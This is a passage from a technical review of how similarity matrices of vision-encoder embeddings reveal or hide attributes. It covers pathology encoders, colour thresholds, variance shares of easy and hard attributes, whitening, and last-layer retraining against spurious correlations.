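An edit can leave other clues to the attribute in place. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of five encoders and could recover an object's usual colour from greyscale and recoloured images. Turning a banana blue would therefore leave some information associated with yellow in its embedding. Edits can also introduce unintended differences. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its rotated copy fell as the rotation angle increased in every encoder tested, most steeply in DINOv2. Rotating a rectangular photograph means cropping it or filling in blank corners, which may account for some of the fall.

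Small edits may also affect the cosine less than other differences between the images do. *Same Space or Not* (2026) used sets of four views in which one view contradicted the rest, for instance because an object had moved. Choosing the view with the lowest mean cosine to the other three identified the contradictory view in only 19% to 22% of 1,000 questions for a range of CLIP and Vision Transformer encoders, below the 25% expected from guessing. When the edit swapped objects, accuracy was 5% to 10%. The cosines probably depended more on the viewpoint than on the edit.

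If neither pairs nor edits are possible, the researcher can sample equal numbers of images from each group. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs with camera records, drew equal numbers for each camera maker, and made sure no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets. They covered the central 95% of each image to hide its subject. A linear classifier using the embeddings from any of the image-text encoders could still identify the maker more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

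Without the covering, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours in one CLIP encoder were taken with the same type of camera as the image (smartphone or non-smartphone). This figure is harder to interpret because people may photograph different subjects with their phones than with other cameras. Equal group sizes don't balance the subjects, and a researcher can only balance attributes that have labels.

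Rendered images can restore the full set of combinations, since 3D software can show any object from any angle in any light, but the encoder may not treat renderings like photographs. Measurements that work on simple scenes may also be hard to repeat on real ones. To study viewing direction, *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) averaged an encoder's features over an 18-pixel square, which always lay inside the object in simple scenes. Some real objects were too thin to contain the square, so their features may include background.

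### Slide and disease in pathology encoders

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from slides, which hold thin slices of tissue stained with two dyes. Pathology encoders turn small patches of scanned slides into embeddings. In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Mishra and Lotter (2025) measured how much the embeddings of six such encoders depended on the individual slide and on the disease. UNI2, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath learned from images alone, while CONCH, PLIP and KEEP learned from images paired with text. The baseline was a version of DINOv2 trained on ordinary photographs.

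The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that none of the six encoders had been pretrained on. Mishra and Lotter took 250 slides for each of four cancers (breast, colon and two kinds of lung cancer) and 50 patches from each slide. They divided the 50,000 patches into five batches and computed a matrix of Euclidean distances for each batch, with the patches sorted by cancer and slide.

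Some slides produce streaks in the plots, but a streak means that a slide's patches are unusually near to or far from patches in general. A single slide's block is hard to see because it is only 50 cells wide in a matrix 10,000 cells wide, so the evidence has to come from a calculation.

Mishra and Lotter used Cliff's delta. For slides, it is the probability that a random pair of patches from the same slide is closer together than a random pair from different slides, minus the probability that it is farther apart. Calculated on all pairs, it is identical to ANOSIM's R. For diseases, they left out pairs from the same slide, so that slide dependence would not count as disease dependence. The averages over the five batches, before and after a colour correction called stain normalisation, were:

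| Encoder | Slide, before | Slide, after | Disease, before | Disease, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2 | 0.751 | 0.692 | 0.144 | 0.112 |
| Virchow2 | 0.615 | 0.547 | 0.120 | 0.084 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.762 | 0.712 | 0.138 | 0.124 |
| CONCH | 0.596 | 0.563 | 0.135 | 0.112 |
| PLIP | 0.700 | 0.557 | 0.152 | 0.093 |
| KEEP | 0.703 | 0.613 | 0.210 | 0.169 |
| DINOv2 (baseline) | 0.367 | 0.326 | 0.066 | 0.059 |

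A value of 0.762 means the pair from the same slide is closer about 88% of the time. KEEP's 0.210 for disease, the highest of the six, corresponds to only about 60%. Differences between encoders on disease are mostly too small to rank them, since UNI2 alone ranged from 0.076 to 0.182 across the batches.

The embeddings may still contain information about disease despite the weak disease figures. Mishra and Lotter note that such encoders generally classify tumours well, and that a few stable features could be enough for this even if most of the embedding varies for other reasons. The labels may also weaken the result, because some patches labelled "breast cancer" may show only healthy tissue. The sampling method separated tissue from blank glass but did not look for tumours.

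The slide figures also include some effect of disease, because patches from the same slide always share a disease, while about three quarters of the pairs from different slides don't. Limiting the different-slide pairs to slides of the same cancer would remove this effect, which is probably small because disease has little effect on the distances.

Laboratories' dyes and procedures differ, so stain normalisation adjusts the colours of each patch towards a common standard. It reduced slide dependence by 5.5% (CONCH) to 20.5% (PLIP). For each of the six encoders, disease dependence fell less in absolute terms but more in proportion, by 10% to 39%. Normalisation therefore didn't make disease stand out more against the differences between slides.

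The colour correction may remove biological information, since tissue with densely packed cell nuclei takes up more of one dye. Alternatively, hospitals with different staining may have supplied different cancers, in which case some of the apparent dependence on disease came from the staining. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

### Is slide dependence a nuisance?

A slide combines one patient's tissue with one staining run and one scan. Mishra and Lotter expected some slide dependence because tissue usually varies more between samples than within one, and these biological differences could help predict how a patient will respond to treatment. They also take the drop after normalisation as a sign that the encoders are not robust to staining. Both readings seem right, but these results don't measure the size of each effect. The slide dependence that remains after normalisation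 could come from the patient, the scanner or the thickness of the slice. Stain normalisation has had limited success against differences between institutions, according to *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (Hoadley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

Both figures for DINOv2, the baseline, are roughly half those of the typical pathology encoder, so training on pathology images seems to have increased slide and disease dependence together. The encoders may have become more sensitive to tissue in general, or they may have learned to register fine differences in staining along with the biology.

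Scanning the same slice on two machines, or staining neighbouring slices in two laboratories, would give matched pairs for separating slide effects from biology. Another approach is to compare medical centres instead of slides. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses the PathoROB benchmark, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres. Its robustness index measures whether biology or the centre dominates among an embedding's nearest neighbours. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared 20 encoders with a related measure and ranked them similarly on three benchmarks (correlation about 0.90). Biology is a less likely explanation for centre effects than for slide effects, though hospitals can differ in the patients they treat.

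Mishra and Lotter's results show how the distances are organised. They didn't intervene on the encoders or test whether any diagnosis changed with the slide, and they mention shortcut learning only as a possibility. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested for shortcut learning by making the centre an increasingly good predictor of the label, much as O'Mahony and colleagues did with position. Accuracy fell substantially for most combinations of encoder and classifier. It held up well for CONCH and KEEP on breast cancer slides, and their embeddings were also among the least dominated by the centre.

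KEEP had the third-highest slide dependence of the six encoders in the earlier study. An encoder can therefore depend strongly on the slide without having a strong tendency to use the centre as a shortcut, which is some evidence that slide dependence partly reflects biology.

### Colour similarity and human thresholds

Colour is easier to control than tissue, because a computer can generate a patch of any colour. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) tests 50 pretrained encoders against the smallest colour differences that people can see. The colours that people can't tell apart from a given colour form a roughly elliptical region around it, and the region's size and direction depend on the colour. Ehab and colleagues took these regions from CIEDE2000, the standard formula for perceived colour difference.

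They chose 18 reference colours at four levels of saturation and kept the luminance constant. Around each reference they sampled 250 colours inside the human region and 250 outside it, within a circle whose radius was twice the ellipse's longer radius. They gave the encoder each colour as a uniform patch and computed the cosine between the patch's embedding and the reference's. The cosines for each reference colour amount to one row of a similarity matrix.

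In every encoder, similarity fell faster in some colour directions than in others, as it does in human vision. To measure how closely each encoder matched human vision, Ehab and colleagues selected the 250 patches most similar to the reference and divided the number that were also in the human region by the number in either set. A perfect match scores 1, but the best encoder, AIM-v2, reached only about 0.22. Encoders trained without labels generally did better than supervised ones, while those trained with text were at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. VGG-16, a much older convolutional network, was competitive with far larger models.

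These scores are puzzlingly low. Choosing 250 of the 500 patches at random would put about 125 of them in the human region, giving a score of 125/375, or one third. An encoder whose similarities simply fell with distance on the colour diagram would score above 0.8, even for an ellipse 2.5 times as long as it is wide. A score of 0.22 means that only about 90 of the 250 patches were in the human region, which is hard to reconcile with maps that show partial agreement. The calculation may have differed from the published description. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the directional pattern is better supported than the conclusion that encoders match human thresholds poorly.

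Agreement over small colour differences is also separate from agreement over the overall arrangement of colours. Ehab and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, which compared 16 networks with human similarity judgements of 93 colours and found a detailed match only for CLIP models. In their own experiment, Ehab and colleagues did not intervene on the encoders. They used uniform patches, which contain no objects, so the results don't show how much colour matters when an encoder has to recognise something.

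### Finding dimensions without choosing an attribute

Sorting a matrix requires the researcher to choose an attribute first. Researchers can instead break the matrix down into a small number of dimensions and ask people afterwards what each one means. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for VGG-16, using 24,102 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object (*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, 2025).

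They simulated a task in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. For the network, they computed the dot products of the three embeddings, treated the pair with the highest value as belonging together and counted the remaining image as the odd one out. From 20 million such choices, they learned a short list of weights y for each image, such that the probability of pairing images i and j rather than either with k was

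exp(yᵢ · yⱼ) / [exp(yᵢ · yⱼ) + exp(yᵢ · yₖ) + exp(yⱼ · yₖ)]

The method allowed no negative weights, so dimensions could not cancel each other out, and it favoured lists with few weights above zero. It produced 70 dimensions, which captured 84% of the variance in the similarities between images. It produced 68 dimensions from 4.7 million human choices.

Two raters looked at the images with high weights on each dimension and judged whether the images shared a visual property, such as being round or green, or a meaning, such as being food. Dimensions based on meaning dominated the human results, while visual and mixed ones dominated in VGG-16. Four other networks showed a similar visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP. Even well-matched human and VGG-16 dimensions differed in detail. On one that seemed to represent animals, VGG-16 gave high weights to cages and mesh and low weights to some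 animals.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) also edited images to check their labels for the dimensions. Examples in the preprint include turning a white toilet black and making bottles more curved. The relevant dimensions mostly rose or fell as expected, which supports the labels. However, the researchers measured changes in the dimensions, not in VGG-16's classifications.

Another test removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the odd-one-out choices. Visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for VGG-16. However, the dimensions were removed from the 70-dimensional summary, not from the network, and the choices came from the same similarities used to produce that summary. The test therefore shows which dimensions determine those similarities, but not which ones VGG-16 needs to name an object.

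A larger study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, qualifies the finding of visual bias. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) computed similarity matrices for 162 models on 22,248 photographs. They approximated each matrix S as WWᵀ, where W gives every image a non-negative weight on each of 50 dimensions, and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. People then labelled a sample of 1,059 dimensions by looking at the 64 images with the highest weights on each.

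Raters judged that 80% of the dimensions most widely shared across networks reflected meaning, alone or together with appearance, and they could not interpret 4%. Among the least shared dimensions, they could not interpret 78%. The proportion labeled purely visual was about the same regardless of how widely the dimensions were shared. A single network can therefore have a visual bias even if the dimensions that networks share are mostly about meaning.

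The dimensions specific to one model also mattered. When the researchers removed dimensions and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the matrix, a dimension's importance had almost no correlation (0.01) with how widely it was shared. Much of an encoder's similarity structure may therefore follow properties that nobody has a label for, which sorting by known attributes would miss. This analysis, too, removed dimensions from a description of the matrix and left the models unchanged.

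## When an attribute the network uses barely shows

Even if the network computes a labelled attribute without error, the attribute may not show up in a sorted matrix when the embeddings vary much more with something else. This is probably the main cause of false negatives when people read these matrices.

### Two attributes of unequal strength

Take two independent binary attributes, s and t, each equal to 1 for half of the test images and -1 for the other half. Suppose an encoder gives image i the embedding

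zᵢ = a sᵢ e₁ + b tᵢ e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions of length one, and a and b are the strengths of the two attributes. Every embedding has squared length a² + b². The cross terms in the dot product vanish because the directions are perpendicular, so the cosine of images i and j is

cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) = (a² sᵢsⱼ + b² tᵢtⱼ) / (a² + b²)

The product sᵢsⱼ is 1 if the images share a value of s and -1 if they don't. In a large balanced test set, tᵢtⱼ averages zero in both cases. The mean cosine is therefore a²/(a² + b²) for pairs that share s and minus that amount for the others, which gives these contrasts:

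contrast for s = 2a² / (a² + b²)

contrast for t = 2b² / (a² + b²)

The squares and hearts of the four-image example are the case a = 2 and b = 1, with contrasts of 1.6 and 0.4.

The fraction a²/(a² + b²) is also the variance share of s, the fraction of the variation among embeddings that s explains. The contrast of a balanced binary attribute is therefore twice its variance share. If s has ten times the variance of t, their contrasts are 1.82 and 0.18.

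A plot sorted by t would look speckled in this case. Pairs that share t have cosines of 1 or -0.82, depending on whether they also share s, and pairs that don't share t have cosines of 0.82 or -1. The average cosines of the two groups differ by only 0.18, while neighbouring cells differ by up to 1.82.

Yet a linear readout can recover t perfectly from the sign of the embedding's component along e₂, however strong s is. If b = 1 and the embeddings also vary randomly along e₂ with a standard deviation of 0.25, the readout gets about one image in 30,000 wrong, whether a is 1 or 100. Its accuracy depends on the strength of t relative to the noise along e₂, whereas the contrast depends on the strength of t relative to everything else in the embedding.

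An attribute's blocks can be faint even when no other attribute dominates. If an encoder represents twenty independent binary attributes equally strongly, each has a contrast of only 0.1.

A permutation test would still detect t. With 1,000 images, shuffled labels would give contrasts with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so a contrast of 0.18 is far larger than chance would produce. Someone who calculates the contrast is unlikely to miss the attribute but may well dismiss it as unimportant.

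### An easy task and a hard one

Trained networks can produce embeddings this lopsided. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small fully connected networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. The first 16 inputs carried an easy attribute, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other 16 carried a hard one, the XOR of two inputs (1 if exactly one of them is 1). Networks trained to report both attributes had similarity matrices much like those of networks trained on a label that the easy attribute predicted perfectly, so the matrices gave little sign that the first group had also learned the hard attribute.

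In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) measured how much of the variance each attribute explained. Their basic network had four hidden layers and two outputs. One output indicated the value of a single input (easy), and the other indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd (hard). The remaining inputs were noise. Both outputs were linear readouts of the last hidden layer, and both were perfectly accurate on new data.

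To calculate an attribute's variance share, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the embedding from the attribute's value, then tested it on other data:

variance share = 1 - (mean squared distance from embedding to prediction) / (mean squared distance from embedding to overall mean)

The easy attribute explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to Lampinen and colleagues' 2025 perspective, *Representation biases*. If the centred embeddings all had similar lengths, the contrasts would be about 1.0 and 0.1.

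The network did use that 5%. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the embeddings predicted for the two values of an attribute, then added or subtracted multiples of it. Moving the embeddings along the hard attribute's direction flipped the hard answer for every input, but didn't change the easy answers unless the move was extremely large. Flipping the hard answers also took a smaller move than flipping the easy ones, as the derivation predicts. At a variance ratio of 10 to 1, the move would be about a third as long.

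Plots of the principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, can also fail to show an attribute the network uses. The first two components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy attribute. With only these two components, the network still got the easy task completely right but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better. Each added easy task pushed the hard attribute about one component later.

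### Learning order and prevalence

The network learned the easy task almost immediately, but the easy attribute's variance kept growing long after accuracy on that task had reached its maximum. It grew especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard task, so learning the hard attribute made the easy one more dominant.

Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard task alone before adding the easy one, to separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty. This narrowed the gap, but the easy attribute still explained more variance, so learning order is only part of the cause.

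Networks tend to learn easy attributes first partly because their embeddings already encode those attributes before training. A linear classifier could recover the easy attribute from an untrained network's embeddings with at least 98% accuracy. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general account. It treats learning as an attempt to find the shortest combined description of a rule and of the data given that rule. A complex rule takes longer to describe, so it shortens the total only if there is enough data for its better predictions to outweigh the added length. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex attributes in the order this account predicts. However, the account concerns which attributes a network selects and doesn't explain why one attribute takes up ten times as much variance as another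 after the network has learned both.

An attribute's prevalence also affects how much variance it explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard attributes. One easy and one hard attribute were each present in 50% of the data, and the other two were each present in 10%. The rare attributes explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, although the networks computed all four perfectly. The researchers suggest that networks learn common attributes earlier because those attributes receive more training updates.

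Part of this difference may come from how often each attribute appears in the test data. An attribute that is present in a fraction p of the images and shifts the embedding by a distance d contributes p(1 - p)d² to the variance. That is 0.25d² at 50% and 0.09d² at 10%, so the rare attribute would explain about a third as much variance even if both shifted the embedding by the same distance. The test data had the same proportions as the training data, so the published comparison includes this effect. A test set with equal numbers of images with and without each attribute would remove it and show how much of the difference comes from training.

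### Several ways to compute XOR

Hard attributes also explain less variance because a network can compute them in several ways that aren't equivalent. Hermann and Lampinen illustrate this with two tiny networks that compute the XOR of two inputs with two hidden units each:

| Inputs | XOR | Network A: "either" and "both" | Network B: "only first" and "only second" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
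| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Network A's readout subtracts the second unit from the first, and network B's adds the two units. In network A, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have identical embeddings, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) are the farthest apart. In network B, (0, 0) and (1, 1) have identical embeddings, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) are the farthest apart. If we measure dissimilarity by squared distance, the correlation between the two networks' matrices is exactly -1, even though both networks give the same, correct output for every input.

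If the four inputs are equally common, XOR explains only a third of the variance in either network, even though the output depends on nothing else. The other two thirds come from the difference between (0, 0) and (1, 1) in network A and between (0, 1) and (1, 0) in network B. An attribute that is just the value of one input avoids this problem, because a single unit can copy it without creating these extra differences.

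Lampinen and colleagues accounted for these alternatives by giving every combination of the four relevant inputs its own label and measuring how much variance all the labels explained together, which captures any function of those inputs. By this measure, the gap remained large when the network had learned both tasks at once. It disappeared, and in some cases slightly reversed, when the network had learned the hard task first. Learning order and the variety of possible solutions therefore seem to explain the gap together in these small networks.

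The equivalent for a sorted matrix is to sort by combinations of the underlying attributes instead of by the network's answer. For example, if a network judges whether two objects in an image have the same colour, sorting the images by both colours could reveal structure that sorting by "same" and "different" would miss. This only works if the researcher knows which attributes the answer depends on.

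The variety of solutions also makes comparisons between networks misleading. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of tasks, with five networks per pair, and compared their matrices. Networks that computed the same two hard attributes could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones. The main analysis used Euclidean distance, but cosine distance gave much the same pattern.

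Hermann and Lampinen found a milder version of this with images. The matrices of two networks trained to classify shape had a correlation of 0.62, but the correlation was only 0.41 for networks trained to classify texture, the harder task. Two untrained networks also reached 0.62, so high agreement between matrices isn't good evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

### Which attribute dominates in image encoders

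The results for images are less predictable. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object, each with ten possible values. Colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance in the layer that averages over locations. In ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, shape explained the most, even though they too had learned colour first.

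The ResNets' preference for shape reversed in another experiment, in which the images contained three objects and each attribute had only two labels. Follow-up tests suggested that the additional objects were the main reason. The differences between attributes were also generally smaller in the last hidden layer than in the averaging layer.

Training settings can also change the result. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave the hard attribute a slight advantage in some small fully connected networks by the end of training. This reversal occurred with Adam, a common training algorithm, but not with ordinary gradient descent. Transformers trained on more complex sequences did not show it.

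A simple attribute does not always hide a complex one, and it would be a mistake to correct every matrix by a fixed amount. The dSprites autoencoder's matrix shows position but hardly any shape. This fits the general pattern of a simple attribute hiding a complex one, but the autoencoder's pixel-based training objective explains it more directly.

### Is it really a bias?

Lampinen and colleagues argue in the 2025 perspective that differences in how a network represents easy and hard attributes lead researchers to the wrong conclusions about what it computes, whether or not we call those differences a bias. Some would object that they are not a bias, because the attributes are different functions that a network would naturally represent differently, and because the differences have real effects. Lampinen and colleagues accept much of this objection.

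There is good evidence that an attribute's variance share affects how much classifiers rely on it. In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the embeddings of finished networks, using easy and hard attributes that predicted the new label equally well. The classifiers relied on the two about equally when both were weakly predictive, but strongly favoured the easy one when both were highly predictive. An attribute with a large variance share may therefore be a likelier shortcut for any classifier later trained on the encoder. Lampinen and colleagues also cite a study by Fel and colleagues of ResNets trained on ImageNet, in which simpler attributes tended to matter more for the network's decisions, although complex ones still contributed.

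But the reply doesn't account for learning order. Two networks can have the same inputs, outputs and test accuracy but different variance shares because one learned the hard task first. They may differ in how easily noise disrupts each answer, but the difference between their matrices doesn't indicate which tasks they perform.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) give a cleaner example in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*. Each of four units responds most strongly to its own preferred direction on a circle, and these directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. For two inputs 90 degrees apart, rotating all four preferred directions by 45 degrees changes the cosine between the inputs' embeddings from 0 to 0.5. A linear readout can recover the input perfectly from either arrangement, and neither arrangement is better for a task that treats all directions alike.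 They say that this sensitivity to rotation may be either a bug or a feature, depending on the scientific goal.

That seems the right way to settle the dispute. If a researcher wants to know what organises the embeddings, a variance share of 5% is correct as it stands. It misleads only if the researcher concludes that the network makes little use of the attribute.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to sort the images by the dominant attribute, s, and then by t, so that s is fixed within each block. In the two-attribute example, pairs that share s have a cosine of 1 if they also share t and 0.82 if they don't. The contrast for t is still 0.18, but the speckle is gone. This requires a label for the dominant attribute and enough images with each combination of values.

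Other remedies change the embeddings before computing the matrix. To compare them, suppose an encoder outputs 84 numbers per image, as in the dSprites tutorial. The easy attribute has a variance of 10 along one direction and the hard attribute a variance of 1 along another. The other 82 directions contain only noise, with a variance of 0.01 each. The approximate results are:

| Treatment | Contrast, easy | Contrast, hard | Standard deviation of the cosines |
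|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Full whitening | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Whitening with a stabiliser of 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Removing the easy direction | 0 | 1.10 | 0.55 |

Full whitening gives the two attributes the same variance, but it also gives every noise direction that variance. The noise's share of the total rises from 7% to 98%, so neither attribute would be visible in a plot. Lampinen and colleagues similarly point out in the perspective that only two dimensions of their basic network's last hidden layer can affect its two outputs, so an analysis that ignored variance would mostly measure noise.

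Adding a stabiliser, ε, limits this problem. The researcher divides each direction by the square root of λ + ε, where λ is the direction's variance, rather than by the square root of λ alone. This leaves a variance of λ/(λ + ε), which is near 1 for directions with a variance well above ε and small for those well below it. In the table, a stabiliser of 0.1 works because it lies between the variance of the hard attribute and that of the noise. With real embeddings, nobody knows in advance where such a gap is or whether there is one, and an attribute with less variance than the noise would stay hidden.

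Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, provide the best recent evidence that whitening can help. They wanted to predict how well each of 70 image encoders would work when connected to a language model, without training every combination. They started with a score based on how often an image's nearest neighbours match those of its caption. Whitening raised the score's rank correlation with actual performance, averaged over three language models, from 0.194 to 0.782. They added the stabiliser because plain whitening could amplify weak directions that may contain mostly noise.

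The improvement suggests that dominant directions had been hiding useful information in many of the encoders. But Yang and colleagues were ranking encoders, so their results don't show that whitening would reveal a given attribute in a sorted matrix. Their stabiliser of 0.0001 also may not suit other encoders, because its effect depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by 10 multiplies the variances by 100, which makes the same stabiliser 100 times smaller relative to them.

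Whitening can also show that a dominant direction had inflated a result. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) measures how well a sum of components, one per concept, describes an embedding. In a constructed example with a strong first concept and a lot of noise elsewhere, the sum explained 81% of the variance before whitening and 51% after. If the embeddings were exactly such a sum, whitening would not change that percentage.

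A researcher can instead weight each dimension so that the matrix matches a target as closely as possible. If the target is a shape matrix, the fitting will favour whichever dimensions carry shape, even if they account for very little of the original variance. The result is then better evidence of whether shape can be decoded than of whether it organises the embeddings, and it needs checking on images not used in the fitting. In simulations, *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) found that reweighting improved the match between matrices but didn't consistently help to identify the model that had generated the data.

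Removing the dominant attribute produces the clearest pattern in the table. If the images are labeled with that attribute, the researcher can subtract from each image's embedding the mean embedding of all images that share its value. In the four-image example, this subtracts (2, 0) from the squares and (-2, 0) from the hearts. This leaves (0, 1) for images on the left and (0, -1) for images on the right, so a matrix sorted by position has perfect blocks.

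The matrix computed after subtracting each shape's mean embedding doesn't show how weak the effect of position originally was. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the blocks would look the same even if position had accounted for only a millionth of the variance. It is therefore important to report how much variance the subtraction removed. Subtraction also works poorly if shape and position are correlated in the test set, because each shape's mean then includes part of the effect of position.

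If nobody knows which attribute is dominant, the researcher can remove the first few principal components. This can change the matrix drastically. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) compared embeddings before and after removing only the first component, and a matrix-based score that is 1 for a perfect match fell to 0.27. In the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, the hard task survived the removal of more components than the easy task did, so this would have brought out the hidden attribute there. But the easy attribute spread over two components when one would have been enough, so removing only the first could have left some of it behind. In an encoder like their single-object ResNets, where shape explained the most variance, removing the first components could delete the attribute the researcher was looking for.

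## Why the matrix and the behaviour can come apart

Faint blocks can lead a researcher to overlook an attribute that the network uses. Clear blocks can also mislead, because the similarity matrix depends only on the encoder, while the network's answers depend on both the encoder and the readout. Replacing the readout can therefore change the answers while the matrix stays the same. It is also possible to change most of the cosines and keep every answer the same, by changing the embeddings and adjusting the readout to match.

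### One encoder, many readouts

The embeddings in the four-image example have the form (2s, p), where s is 1 for squares and -1 for hearts, and p is 1 on the left and -1 on the right. A linear readout with weights a and b computes the score 2as + bp and answers "square" if the score is positive. Changing only the shape in an image changes the score by 4a, and changing only the position changes it by 2b. The cosines don't depend on a or b, so the matrix is the same for all of these readouts:

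| Weights (a, b) | Score | Square on the left | Heart on the left | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2s | 2 | -2 | Shape alone |
| (1, 1) | 2s + p | 3 | -1 | Shape, though position shifts the score |
| (1, 3) | 2s + 3p | 5 | 1 | Position, though shape shifts the score |
| (0, 1) | p | 1 | 1 | Position alone |

If every training square is on the left and every training heart on the right, all four readouts fit the training labels perfectly. The encoder can then influence which one training produces. With squares labelled 1 and hearts labelled -1, each training embedding multiplied by its label is (2, 1). Gradient descent from zero weights therefore moves them only in the direction (2, 1), and the resulting score is a multiple of 4s + p. The cosine weights shape and position in the same 4 to 1 ratio, so the matrix would correctly predict which attribute the readout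 relies on more.

That prediction holds only for this way of training the readout. Different starting weights could give a different ratio, and penalising the absolute size of the weights would make the readout ignore position altogether. Training it on balanced images labelled by position would make it ignore shape.

### Retraining only the last layer

O'Mahony and colleagues changed a network's behaviour this way on two collections of photographs, Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds after the birds have been pasted onto new backgrounds. About 95% of the training birds are on a background that matches their type. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men make up only 1% of the training images.

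They trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on each collection and then froze its encoder. To find images that broke the shortcut without having labels for it, they picked out images whose class score was close to zero, where the network was unsure. They removed likely labelling errors, clustered the remaining images by their embeddings and looked through the clusters for a pattern. One CelebA cluster contained blond people with features associated with men. They then retrained the last layer on a balanced selection from the clusters, with these results:

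| Collection | Last layer | Worst-group accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Original | 68.4% | 98.1% |
| Waterbirds | Retrained | 87.8% | 97.3% |
| CelebA | Original | 47.8% | 95.4% |
| CelebA | Retrained | 85.5% | 90.9% |

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the classifier handles worst, rose by 19.4 points on Waterbirds and 37.7 points on CelebA. The encoder's weights stayed fixed, so every image kept its embedding. An RSM of the last hidden layer would therefore be identical for both classifiers, and no analysis of it could distinguish them.

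The problem was also hard to see in a two-dimensional plot of the CelebA embeddings. The larger groups mostly hid the small ones, and clustering all the images did not isolate them. The small groups were much easier to see after O'Mahony and colleagues selected the uncertain images using the class scores, which depend on the readout.

### Where the retraining method comes from

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They retrain the last layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which all combinations of label and shortcut are equally common. They argue that this works because ordinary training often teaches the encoder both attributes, but the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

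To test this, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Training images | Original test backgrounds | Grey test backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
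| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On grey backgrounds, all four networks recognised the birds about equally well. Even the encoder of the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background captured the differences between the birds, though pretraining on ImageNet probably helped.

The last row makes the 73.8% harder to interpret. A network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned the shortcut, but it did almost as badly on the original images. Apparently, unfamiliar backgrounds can lower worst-group accuracy about as much as a fairly strong shortcut in the training data.

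Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining. They trained a smaller network on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture that defined the label. When the upper digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy fell to 0% on test images with all combinations, because the network relied on the upper digit alone. A logistic regression on the network's embeddings could still classify the lower picture accurately if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the upper digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, the regression could classify all three kinds of picture.

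In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared encoders from ordinary training with encoders from methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. After they retrained the last layer of each on data without the spurious correlation, the ordinary encoders were highly competitive, though architecture and pretraining strongly affected the results. Two networks can therefore differ greatly in what they rely on while their encoders contain similar information about the attribute that defines the label. The study measured decodability, so its results don't show how similar the RSMs would be.

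### Later tests of retraining

Retraining the last layer had sometimes helped even when the held-out images were as imbalanced as the training images, which was hard to explain. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) initially suspected that training had collapsed each class's embeddings onto a single point, dominated by the most common combination of label and shortcut. Their experiments on two image and two text datasets didn't support this.

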